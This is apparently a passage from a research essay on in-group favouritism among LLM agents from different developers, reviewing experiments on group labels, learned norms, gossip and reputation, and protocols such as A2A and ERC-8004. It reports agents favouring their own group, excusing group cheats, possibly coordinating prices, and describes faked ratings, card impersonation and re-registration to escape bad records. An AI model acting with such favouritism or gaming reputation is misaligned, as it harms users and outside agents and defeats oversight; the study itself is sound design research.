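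Hiding a source does some harm when information about it is useful. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) studied agents that debate a question and can see which answer is their own and which is a peer's. On medical exam questions, the model Qwen-32B switched to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without the ownership labels, the figures were 51% and 49%. Agents then gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but also replaced a wrong answer with a peer's right one 14.9% less often.

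Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how reliable the peer is. If agents were equally likely to make either kind of switch before the change, hiding ownership improves their answers unless the peer is right in more than about 81% of the disagreements where one of them is right. Choi and colleagues' debaters ran on the same model, so neither was generally more reliable. Hiding ownership could worsen the answers of an agent working with a much more capable one.

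Labels may also carry information about risk. If one of five model families fails at a task 30% of the time and the other four fail 5% of the time, agents that choose partners blindly will find that their partners fail 10% of the time. An orchestrator that knows the providers can avoid the weak family and keep the rate at 5%, but agents that deal with each other directly have no orchestrator to do this.

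Accountability among peers is harder to replace. If each agent keeps the same identifying number throughout, its peers can still remember what it did, and hiding the developer removes only the group record. That would mostly be a gain, since a group record does little to deter refusal to cooperate. But a bad reputation also puts pressure on the developer, the one party that can correct the behaviour of all its agents at once, and hiding the label removes that pressure.

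If agents also receive new numbers for each task, peers cannot hold individuals to account either. Suppose an agent that refuses to help a peer has a 0.6 probability of needing that peer's help later, but two thirds of these later meetings take place under a new number. The probability r that refusing loses the agent later help then falls from 0.6 to 0.2. This is below the one third needed for cooperation when b = 3 and c = 1, so the agent does better by refusing.

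The orchestrator can make up for the loss, because it can identify the agent behind each number and stop assigning partners to those that misbehave. The other agents then depend on it to detect offences and judge them fairly, and they cannot check its decisions. If one of the developers runs the orchestrator, that developer could protect its own agents, much as a group that controls a punishment fund could protect its own members.

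Hiding labels is riskier when agents have opposed interests. A buyer negotiating with five sellers would want to know if three of them came from the same developer, because those three might coordinate their prices. If the system hides this, the three sellers may still recognise each other by style or a prearranged signal, leaving only the buyer uninformed. Hiding tags can also reduce cooperation when agents must give up a lot to help, as it did in Hammond and Axelrod's runs that doubled this loss.

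Del Giudice and colleagues designed their games so that agents' interests did not conflict, but the agents may have inferred a conflict from the instructions, which stated that the elected leader would be the group's only direct channel of communication with humans. One agent, told it was a GPT model, wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Part of the split may therefore come from a perceived contest for influence.

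## Stakes, observed norms and individual records among AI agents

Hiding the developer label removes one cue for favouring one's own kind, but agents that work together for a long time may also learn favouritism from seeing how others behave. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) measured these two influences separately. Each society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Circle and Square. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent had a log of about thirty events, with the giver, the recipient, their groups and the amount given.

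After the ten rounds, each agent made several decisions about two candidates, one from each group, with no memory of its other decisions. Chen set up these decisions in pairs that differed in a single respect, such as whether the agent saw its log or the candidates' labels. Favouritism is the in-group candidate's points minus the out-group candidate's, and it cannot exceed ten. The label effect is the favouritism that visible labels add when the agent has no log. The history effect is the favouritism that the log adds when labels are visible. Chen ran the tests on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main ones on three Claude models.

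### When agents can keep the points

In the version of the task without a stake, the agent must give away all ten points, so it loses nothing by favouring its group. Wang and colleagues gave their 64 agents a task of this kind. In the version with a stake, the agent may also keep points for itself, as a donor does when it refuses to help in the donation game.

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, with a stake | History effect, costless | History effect, with a stake |
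|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| gpt-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 7.0 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When agents could not keep points, the label effect was above 3 points on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models. On all 12, it fell by about 2 to 7 points when agents could keep points. In that version, the history effect was positive on 13 models and between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of them. The history effect was small when agents could not keep points because they already gave most of the points to the insider based on the label alone, which left history little to add.

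The result for agents with nothing to lose by giving was sensitive to small changes in the instructions. In the original version, agents without a log gave all ten points to one candidate in more than half of their decisions. This share fell to 25% when Chen deleted the sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way, and to zero when Chen added the option to keep points.

The label effect shrinks less when measured as a share of what agents give away than when measured in points. With the option to keep points, agents kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6. The insider therefore got roughly 4.3 of the six points given, or 72%, compared with about 81% when the label effect was 6.2. An agent that keeps seven of its ten points can favour the insider by at most three.

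Part of the history effect also comes from greater generosity, which leaves more points to divide unequally. Agents without a log kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while agents with one kept at most 2.8 on every model except GPT-6 Astra and gpt-4.1-nano.

Generosity alone does not explain the effect of history. Agents on gpt-4.1-mini favoured strangers with their own label by 3.5 points more after ten logged rounds than without a log. The effect grew with the length of the log. It was close to its maximum after two rounds on gpt-5.6-luna, but was still rising after ten on gpt-4.1.

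Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, also found that favouritism builds up over time. Twenty agents running on one of six small open-weight models interacted for 500 turns, and in each turn an agent chose how to treat a random partner, for example by cooperating, criticising or gossiping. Each act changed the agents' trust in each other by a fixed amount, on a scale from 0 to 1. When group labels were visible, agents trusted their in-group more by 0.014 to 0.100, depending on the model, and the gap was still growing at the end. Trust in the two groups was about equal when labels were hidden. Visible labels changed who received friendly acts but did not make hostile acts more frequent, so a count of hostile acts would have missed the bias.

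Lee also limited each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance in every ten of its turns, and the bias fell in all six models. Agents could not keep unused acts for themselves, so this does not show that a stake reduces favouritism. The limit also replaced excess acts with neutral ones, which left agents fewer ways to express a preference.

### What agents have seen their group do

To find out what agents learn from their history, Chen replaced the live rounds with scripted logs. The agents then divided points and could keep some for themselves. They saw no labels in these tests but could recognise the candidates by their identifiers. The table shows the resulting favouritism, which is negative if the outsider got more.

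| Model | Each group favours itself | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Groups favour themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 8.8 | 0.3 | −8.7 | −8.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
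| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Under the even-handed script, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points in all fifteen OpenAI models. It turned negative in all of them when the agent's own group favoured outsiders. Chen concludes that agents conform to what they have seen their group do, rather than having a fixed attachment to it. The reversal is good evidence that the models are not merely repeating what psychology texts say about groups, because those texts describe people who favour insiders.

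The models seem both to follow habits and to return favours. Thirteen of the fifteen showed at least 4.5 points of favouritism when the log contained only their own past decisions, which gave them nothing to repay. Repayment could still explain part of the pattern, because in a partisan script the insider has probably been generous to the agent, and an agent that returns favours would then favour the insider.

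Chen also found that, after live rounds, agents still favoured members of their own group when labels were hidden. On 14 of 15 models, this bias nearly vanished when the candidates appeared under new names. The agents had remembered which individuals belonged to which group, so hiding labels only after agents have worked together may not stop the favouritism.

### Models that split evenly until others take sides

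GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of its 592 replies after live rounds. Each of its societies consisted of copies of the same model, which all began with even splits and so saw only even splits. Given a script in which each group favoured itself, Astra favoured insiders by 5.6 points. This bias was 0.2 points when the script showed only Astra's own past decisions and 5.0 when it showed only those of others, so Astra was following the others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also split points evenly in live play, and favoured insiders by 5.7 points when the groups in the script favoured themselves.

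Claude Opus 5.5 also split evenly in live play, but it resisted the partisan script, giving insiders only 0.8 points more than outsiders. It did copy a group that favoured outsiders, and it rewarded a generous outsider. In Chen's tests, it therefore adopted generosity towards outsiders far more readily than favouritism towards its own group.

Astra and Opus 5.5 would look equally fair if each were tested only among its own copies. If a developer placed them among partisan agents from elsewhere, Astra would probably start to take sides and Opus 5.5 probably would not. This is an inference from scripted logs, in which every agent follows the same norm for ten rounds. Chen did not mix models within a society, so it is unclear how many partisan agents it would take to change Astra's behaviour.

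### A stingy insider and a generous outsider

The last column of the table shows what happens when individuals' records conflict with their groups' behaviour. Both groups favour their own members, but one candidate is an insider who has given the agent only 0 to 2 points out of 10 every time, and the other is an outsider who has given it 8 to 10. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider. The four smallest, gpt-4.1-nano, gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, gave more to the stingy insider.

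Comparing this column with the first shows how much weight each model gives to an individual's record, because the scripts differ only in how the two candidates have behaved. Favouritism changes by 17.6 points out of a possible 20 on gpt-5.6-luna (from 8.8 to −8.8), by 8 on gpt-4.1 and by 1.7 on gpt-4.1-mini. An outsider dealing with agents on gpt-4.1-mini therefore gains little by being generous, since even the best record earns it less than the worst record earns an insider. For help across group lines, r in the inequality r × b > c is then close to zero.

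These results are for hidden labels. When labels were visible, gpt-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the insider by 0.5, and gpt-4o went from favouring the outsider by 1.3 points to favouring the insider by 1.4. Showing the label therefore led two of the eleven models to give less weight to information about the individuals, which is another reason to hide it.

The script also makes the contrast as strong as it could be. Each candidate always treated the agent the same way, and the agent experienced this treatment itself. Outside a laboratory, an agent would often have to rely on other agents' reports about a stranger, which could be mixed or false.

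### Gossip and records of past play

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can build reputations from such reports. Their agents play the donation game with partners they never meet again, so only third parties can return help. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism, and later donors read these messages before they decide. In theory, cooperation can last if agents give the next round's payoff a weight of at least c/b, a condition of the same form as Nowak's.

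| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested. But when agents knew which round would be the last, most reasoning models refused to help even with gossip, since nobody could punish a final refusal. Cooperation also fell sharply when agents could post only a 1 or a 0 and had no agreed meaning for either. Even when the meanings were fixed in advance, several models did worse than with full messages.

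In a further test, two attackers always refused to help, praised each other and made false accusations against the other agents. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they checked the messages against their own experience and helped the attackers less. The attackers are the closest thing to a partisan group in this experiment. A larger group might be harder to expose, because its members would write a larger share of the messages.

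Records helped much less in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which paired six models with each other in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, and told every agent to maximise its own points. Average payoffs in single games were 0.07 on a scale where 0 means that everyone refuses to cooperate and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The average rose to 0.32 when agents saw how their new partner had played in its last three rounds, but only to 0.23 when they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. It reached 0.59 when agents played repeatedly with the same partner.

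The incentives do not explain the weak effect. In Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating takes 1 point from an agent and gives its partner 2, and another round follows with probability 0.8, well above the 0.5 that cooperation requires in theory. Agents refused to cooperate with 80% to 100% of partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good record helped an agent little.

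The two experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Zhu and colleagues' agents read judgements, while Tewolde and colleagues' agents read lists of moves and judged for themselves. Zhu and colleagues report results for each model separately, and Tewolde and colleagues mixed models that may interpret the same record differently. The future also carried more weight in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment (0.99, compared with 0.8 in the other), though Tewolde and colleagues found that records worked slightly better when further rounds were less likely. Neither experiment gave agents group labels, so neither shows whether agents would believe praise for an outsider as readily as praise for an insider.

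### Reprimands from the agent's own group

Chen extended the logs of the ten live rounds with five more rounds, in which two members of the agent's own group excluded and exploited it while the others went along. On 12 of 15 models, the agents then gave much less even to members who had taken no part. They mostly kept the points for themselves and did not start to favour the other group.

After the mistreatment, the offenders apologised, they returned the points, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or nothing happened. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, agents on gpt-5.6-terra favoured their own group by 2.3 points if nothing had happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the points were returned and 9.3 after a reprimand. On 14 of 15 models, the agents' stated attachment to the group was highest after a reprimand. On the stronger models, the victim still gave the offenders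 almost nothing.

Chen suggests that designers could use reprimands to repair trust. But the reprimand restored favouritism, which works against cooperation between groups. The victim was also an insider, whereas in-group policing protects outsiders. Whether a reprimand on behalf of an outsider would make agents treat outsiders better is untested.

In another of Chen's scripts, a member of the agent's group was caught cheating, and agents could give up 1 point to disown the cheat publicly. On 14 of 15 models, 96% to 100% did so. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, the share fell to 44% on gpt-4.1, 42% on gpt-4o and 8% on o3. Agents on these models followed the group's verdict, so they would probably also excuse wrongs against outsiders if their group did. Agents on several models were also 1 to 4.3 points more lenient towards a cheat from their own group than towards one from the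 other group.

Agents punished the member who cheated, not the whole group. The cheat received nothing on 14 of 15 models, while agents' treatment of uninvolved members changed by less than 1 point. These agents knew every member individually, so they did not need to rely on a single reputation for the whole group.

### Offers to change group

Chen tested whether agents would change groups, which might weaken favouritism if it follows the group label. Twelve agents were placed in three groups with unequal wealth and, after ten rounds, each was offered a free move to another group. Across 2,304 offers, agents on eight of the fifteen models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. Members of the poorest group also seldom moved, and most explained that their own group had treated them well.

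An invitation from the richest other group had more effect on some models than on others. All agents on gpt-4o-mini accepted it, as did 93% on gpt-4o and about half on gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.1, but at most 3% accepted on six models with strong history effects. The Claude models hardly ever accepted.

Moving to a new group changed whom agents favoured but did not make them less partisan. On 14 of 15 models, an agent that had moved gave more to strangers from its new group than to strangers from its old one. On most models, the established members at first gave about 9 points to an old member and about 1 to the newcomer. Like the newcomers in Jeong and colleagues' model of naturalisation, the agent had to wait for the benefits of its new tag, but it had no fixed date of approval.

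### Similar peers and wrong answers

Agents can favour their own kind when deciding whom to believe as well as whom to give to. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, a short description of a fictional person. Each agent answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. The researchers measured how often agents that were right at first switched to a wrong answer from either peer.

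When both peers were wrong, agents usually preferred the similar peer's answer, and the preference grew with the difference between the two personas. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4o adopted the similar peer's wrong answer 4 percentage points more often than the other peer's at the smallest difference and 21 points more often at the largest. For Qwen3-8B, the gap grew from 0 to 36 points.

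At the largest difference, GPT-4o answered 53% of the questions correctly when both peers were wrong, 58% when only the dissimilar peer was right, and 87% when only the similar peer was right. Agents thus made little use of correct information from an outsider. GPT-4o's bias toward similar peers was stronger in subjects where it was less accurate on its own, and it persisted when three peers were dissimilar and only one was similar.

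A persona, unlike an arbitrary label, can also indicate competence. In one of Lei and colleagues' example prompts, a software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist, and an agent might reasonably trust the data scientist more on a technical question. Agents also faced no penalty for wrong answers, and Chen's results suggest that bias can be larger when nothing is at stake.

Removing the persona descriptions brought the preference close to zero. Lei and colleagues also tried three remedies that leave the personas visible, all on GPT-4o with the MMLU-Pro questions:

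- An identity-blind instruction told the agent to judge each answer by its correctness and to ignore any similarity with the peer who gave it.
- Structured reasoning made the agent list reasons why each answer might be wrong and then why each might be right.
- Simulated advisers had the agent write the views of a neutral logician and a sceptic before it decided.

All three reduced the bias, and the simplest, the identity-blind instruction, reduced it most. A developer can easily add such an instruction, but only to its own agents. Another developer that wanted its agents to trust one another could leave it out.

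### Larger populations and selection

Chen's evidence comes from one kind of task and from only four to eight societies per condition. Only Chen has repeated the main tests, and only on the three Claude models. Rewriting the instructions in plain prose cut the history effect from 3.8 to −0.1 on gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.5 to 0.6 on gpt-4o, but nine stronger models showed an effect above 2 points under all four wordings. The groups had arbitrary names, whereas with a real developer's name, a model may draw on what it has learned about that developer's agents.

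Results from eight agents may also be a poor guide to how eight hundred would behave. The history effect on gpt-4.1-mini fell from 6.0 points with two agents in each group to 3.5 with nine, probably because agents find it harder to remember which group each agent belongs to. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that interaction can strengthen, create or overturn the biases of individual models, and that these effects do not change in simple proportion to group size.

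*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) shows how such differences could arise. The paper simulates 100 simple learning agents that exchange opinions on yes-or-no questions and come to trust those they agree with. Some agents overestimate how much they agree with members of their own arbitrary group and underestimate how much they agree with outsiders. Depending on how strong this bias is and how many agents have it, the population splits into two camps unrelated to the groups, into camps that match them, or into groups that distrust each other whatever their opinions. Testing one agent can measure its bias but cannot predict which of these outcomes will follow. The study used language models only to check the learning rule, and no agent in the simulation gives up anything to help another.

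The agents in Chen's experiments do not reproduce or copy more successful ones, so the results do not show which behaviour would spread. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this kind of selection for models in general by letting users switch to whichever model earned more. Selection lowered average payoffs from 0.07 to 0.02 in single games, but raised them from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games, because models that could sustain cooperation did well there. The researchers could not apply the method to the games with records, in which partners change every round. It is therefore unknown whether selection would favour models that judge outsiders by their individual records, as it favoured De and colleagues' reciprocators.

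## Matching, shared records and enforcement in systems with agents from many developers

Some kinds of AI agents become more common than others, even though agents do not have offspring. How this happens determines which simulation results are likely to apply to them.

### What replaces reproduction

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes several processes that can select among agents. Developers train models by adjusting their parameters step by step towards an objective. Users and developers drop models that perform badly, and developers copy and vary successful prompts, the written instructions that steer a model. (The first author is Lewis Hammond, not the Ross Hammond of the grid model.)

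User adoption of AI models resembles the rule in Gross and colleagues' model, where an agent can copy a successful agent from either group. A company can switch to any developer's AI model, so a successful one does not have to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Prompts can spread even faster, because anyone who can read one can reuse it.

Hammond and colleagues summarise an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies of successful earlier ones. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. The same kind of selection had different results with different models, though the figures may not hold for current models because those tested date from 2024 or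 earlier.

Further training differs most from the simulations, because the developer chooses the objective. A developer could train its agents to help outsiders even when doing so lowers the agents' own payoff, a behavior that selection on the grid would work against. Whether such agents remain common depends on whether users keep choosing them.

The ethnocentric majority in Hammond and Axelrod's grid model depends on offspring settling beside their parents. The error rates and fees at which universal cooperators overtake that majority also depend on this, so designers have no reason to expect the same values among AI agents. The results on common funds and reputations should carry over more easily, because they mostly come from models without a grid and depend on who learns of a refusal and responds to it.

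One feature of the grid, competition for space, does have a counterpart among AI agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that selecting agents by their performance relative to others could favour traits such as aggression and spite towards out-groups. Suppose that users compare the score of each developer's agents with the average score of the other developers' agents, and that there are D developers. An agent that helps an outsider reduces its developer's lead by c, and by a further b/(D − 1) because the help raises the rivals' average. Help from an outsider increases the lead by b + c/(D − 1). If r is again the probability that refusing an outsider loses the agent a later act of help, helping pays when

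r > (c + b/(D − 1)) / (b + c/(D − 1)).

At b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed 0.43 with ten developers and 0.6 with four, compared with one third when users look only at absolute scores. With two developers, r would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If two developers dominate a market and users choose strictly by comparing them, even perfect records cannot make it worthwhile for their agents to help each other.

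### Levers that designers could use

The table lists the conditions that can widen cooperation in the models, and the settings in an AI system that most resemble them.

| Lever | Variable in the model | Similar setting in an AI system | Kind of evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | share of meetings within the group, p | how often the system pairs agents from different developers | simulation, human experiment | refusing outsiders pays if they cannot respond |
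| Movement | chance of moving, m | how often agents get new partners | simulation | partners no longer meet again, and bystanders stop punishing |
| Unreliable markers | rate of error in tags | whether agents see one another's developer | simulation, AI experiment | agents recognise one another's style, or lose track of offenders |
| Tolerance | accepted difference, T | an instruction to ignore a peer's origin | simulation, AI experiment | agents without the instruction exploit those that have it |
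| Overlapping groups | memberships K, shared memberships required L | teams and tools that cut across developers | simulation, human experiment | memberships line up with developers |
| Joint stakes | gain from acting together | tasks that need agents from two developers | simulation, AI experiment | agents that see labels split into factions anyway |
| Common fund | yield of the shared good | a bonus pool for all developers' agents | simulation, human experiment | free-riders spread when rewards for contributing are small |
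| Individual records | chance that a refusal becomes known and has consequences, r | a log of each agent's conduct that every developer's agents can read | simulation, human experiment, AI experiment | fresh identities and fake ratings |
| In-group policing | chance of detection, d | developers correct their own agents | mathematical model; none for AI agents that wrong outsiders | the developer gains from the offence |
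| Third-party enforcement | size and chance of the penalty | an operator that withholds work or payment | simulation, human experiment, AI experiment | the enforcer favours its own side |

The AI experiments behind these rows were short and ran in systems the researchers controlled. In an open system, the operator can decide whom agents meet and what they see, but each developer decides how to train and instruct its own agents.

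### Routing among four developers

Suppose four developers each supply a quarter of the agents in a system. A router, the program that pairs agents, is w times as likely to choose a partner from an agent's own developer as from any one of the other developers. The four developers then have weights of w, 1, 1 and 1, so the share of meetings between agents from different developers is 3/(3 + w).

An agent that refuses an outsider saves c = 1 but loses r × b in later help. At b = 3, it gains a net 0.4 points per refusal if r is 0.2, and loses a net 0.5 points if r is 0.5.

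| Weight on own developer, w | Meetings between developers | Cooperation if all agents favour their own developer | Gain from refusing outsiders, per 100 meetings, r = 0.2 | The same, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 25% | +30 | −37.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | +20 | −25 |
| 9 | 25% | 75% | +10 | −12.5 |

Routing changes how often an agent meets outsiders, and so how much it gains or loses by refusing them, but not whether refusing them is beneficial. Favouritism is beneficial at every w when r = 0.2 and at no w when r = 0.5.

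Overall cooperation in the third column rises from 25% to 75% as the router sorts agents more strongly, even though no agent ever helps one from another developer. A router that learns from past success would probably raise w on its own, because pairs from the same developer succeed more often.

Routing can also change r, depending on who responds to a refusal. If only other developers' agents respond, r cannot exceed the probability that the refuser's next partner comes from another developer, which is 3/(3 + w). This is above one third only if w is below 6. Without a shared record, only the agent that was turned away can respond. With ten agents from each developer and 40 further meetings, the refuser has a 64% chance of meeting that agent again at w = 1, 49% at w = 3 and 28% at w = 9, and 28% is too low to deter refusal. If agents from all four developers consult a shared record and act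 on it, r no longer depends on w, because any partner can respond.

### What agent cards reveal about origin

The most widely supported standard for such meetings is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets an agent delegate tasks to one built by another company. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol, and its maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and moved the project to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. Public use is much more limited. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish an agent card, the file in which an agent describes itself. Only ten of them publish a card that a program following the standard can read.

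The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a card to include a name, a description, the agent's skills and the web addresses where others can reach it. An optional provider field gives an organisation's name and a link, and Google Cloud uses "Google" as its example. There is no standard field for the model the agent runs on.

The provider is whoever offers the service, which could be a travel company that uses another firm's model. Agents with different providers may run on the same model, and one provider's agents may run on different models, so the provider field is an unreliable guide to how an agent will behave. Agents could still favour others with the same provider, since Del Giudice and colleagues' agents split into factions even over meaningless colours.

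A provider can leave the field blank, but this does not hide an agent's origin. Ghumare points out that the card goes into the context of the model that reads it, and the compulsory name, description and web address can all reveal the developer. To hide the origin, an operator would have to rewrite the card and pass messages through an intermediary.

Builders also have to match tasks with agents themselves. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry of agents and describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so a builder needs either a language model or their own routing table to do the matching. The builder therefore sets w, perhaps without noticing. If a language model does the matching and reads provider names, any preference for its own model family could affect which agents get the work.

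A card may also have a cryptographic signature, which shows that nobody has altered the card since signing, but not whether the organisation behind the key deserves trust. Clients that do not check signatures can accept a copy of a trusted agent's card in which only the web address differs, and send their tasks to an impostor.

### Public ratings and how to fake them

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) argued in *ERC-8004* that A2A worked within organisations and assumed that agents already trusted each other. They proposed public registries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In a later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an identity registry gives each agent a lasting number and a link to its description, a reputation registry holds clients' ratings, and a validation registry holds the results of independent checks.

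The identity belongs to an account, and the account's owner can transfer the identity to someone else. A commenter in *ERC-8004*, the proposal's discussion thread, objected that an agent's signature does not cover its language model under either standard, even though changing the model can change the agent's behavior a lot. An owner could therefore replace the model and keep the reputation earned with the old one.

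Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to May 2026. Owners had registered more than 170,000 agents, but only 3%, 4% and 15% of those on each chain, respectively, had a valid description and a working service. At least 98.7% of ratings on each chain came without evidence that the rater had dealt with the agent. The researchers found no validation registry in operation.

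The reputation registry blocks owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can rate them from a new account. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Suppose an agent has ten ratings averaging 80 out of 100 and clients require an average of 90. Ten fake ratings of 100 would raise the average to 90, and at the median fee of $0.0027 per rating on Base, they would cost the owner less than three cents.

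Damaging a competitor can take even less effort. An agent with ten ratings averaging 95 falls below 90 after a single rating of zero, so a few partisan agents could damage the records of many outsiders. The registry also accepts values far outside the usual scale. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero. Clients can protect themselves by counting only raters they trust, but they then need another way to find out whom to trust.

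To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each rater. By this measure, 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base belonged to suspicious clusters. Without those raters, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents, respectively, would have no ratings left. A shared source of money does not prove shared control, since unrelated people may have bought currency from the same exchange. But the largest clusters also reused the same scores and tags, which suggests automated rating.

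Even honest ratings would miss much of the favouritism in the models, because clients usually rate work that an agent has done for them, and an agent that favours its own developer may turn outsiders away before any work begins. Under the later draft of the standard, a client needed the agent's signed permission to rate it, which the agent would normally give on accepting a task, so a rejected client would have been unable to rate it. In the registries that Xiong and colleagues studied, anyone can rate an agent, but a genuine complaint about a refusal looks just like a false one because neither comes with proof of payment.

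A2A has a status for rejected tasks, which could supply the missing evidence, but the protocol has no public record of rejections. Agents may also reject tasks for good reasons, so such a record would need to show how often an agent rejects similar requests from its own developer's agents and from others. An agent that rejects 10% of requests from its own developer's agents and 40% of similar requests from others is probably showing favouritism, while one that rejects 40% of both may just be busy.

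### Starting again under a new name

An agent with a bad record can abandon it and register again. Suppose it can refuse to help ten outsiders before its record turns bad, saving 10 points, and a new identity is practically free. If other agents refuse to help newcomers in their first two meetings, the agent loses 6 points by starting again and still gains 4 points overall. Refusing help in the first four meetings would deter it, as would refusing help in the first two and requiring a deposit worth more than 4 points that it forfeits for bad conduct.

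However, honest newcomers go through the same waiting period, which puts new developers at a disadvantage. If most newcomers come from new developers, refusing to help newcomers becomes another way of refusing to help outsiders.

Credentials that tie an agent to a verified person or company make it harder for the agent to start again under a new identity. They would also make it possible to keep one record for all of a developer's agents. Such a record can discourage a developer from training all its agents to refuse outsiders, because observers would see a refusal whichever agent they watched, and all the agents would lose help. Individual records are still necessary to discourage a single agent with unusual instructions, since a group record hardly deterred the one refuser in the earlier example of ten red agents.

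### Ratings that follow the money

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who work at the payments firm Circle, object in *Anduin* that credentials certify identity, not quality of service. Human curators cannot vet every agent in an open market. Evaluators who hold a payment until they have checked the work may set a $1 minimum, although a typical payment is one cent.

Their alternative relies on past payments. They collected 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that agents had made through x402, a protocol for paying automatically for web services. The rating of an unfamiliar provider is then worked out in three steps:

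1. The system lists the providers that the buyer already pays.
2. It finds other buyers who pay the same providers.
3. It measures how much those buyers have paid the unfamiliar provider, but counts no more than the payments to the shared providers can support.

If the buyer has paid two providers $5 and $3, an unfamiliar provider can score at most $8 under the strictest version of the rule. A fraudster who wants a score of $4 from fake buyers alone must have them spend $4 at those two honest providers, and does not get this money back. Payments between the fraudster's own accounts cost only transaction fees.

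In a simulated attack on the ratings of 813 buyers, manipulation required spending an amount equal to 20% of what the buyers spent in total, about 23 times as much as under a common method that recommends whatever similar buyers use. For 23.6% of buyers, a looser version of the rule ranked the provider they chose next first, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers.

The ratings depend on the buyer's existing circle, and a provider with no chain of payments to the buyer gets no rating. If the buyers around an agent have paid only one developer's services, all other services stay unrated for that agent. A router that favours partners from the same developer would reduce contact with other developers' agents and make the records less complete. The test measures whether the ratings predict buyers' choices, which may be poor or based on favouritism.

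*AgentValve* (2026) uses trust networks to limit payments instead of ranking providers. Each agent sets how much it is willing to risk with those it trusts. Fake accounts that extend unlimited trust to one another do not increase what honest agents risk with them. A high public score does not limit how much a buyer can lose to a provider that has faked it.

### Disputes and neutral enforcers

Under the ERC-8004 draft, anyone can attach a response to a rating, such as evidence of a refund or a warning that the rating is spam. Nobody decides which side is right, and the draft leaves penalties to separate validation services. A2A does not handle payment, so its users need another system if they want to withhold money during a dispute.

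In the same *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the builders of a service called AgentChain describe a stricter procedure. The client deposits the payment, the worker puts up collateral, and anyone may challenge the result for a limited time. If there is a disagreement, the procedure narrows it to a single step of the computation and checks that step, and the losing side forfeits its collateral. This is the builders' own account. The method seems to require work that a computer can repeat exactly, so it could not establish whether an agent rejected a task out of favouritism.

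A neutral enforcer would need to see how agents from all developers behave, be able to take away more than a refusal saves, and gain nothing by favouring one side. Each of the obvious candidates lacks something:

- Developers can identify and correct their own agents, but may profit when these agents refuse a competitor's.
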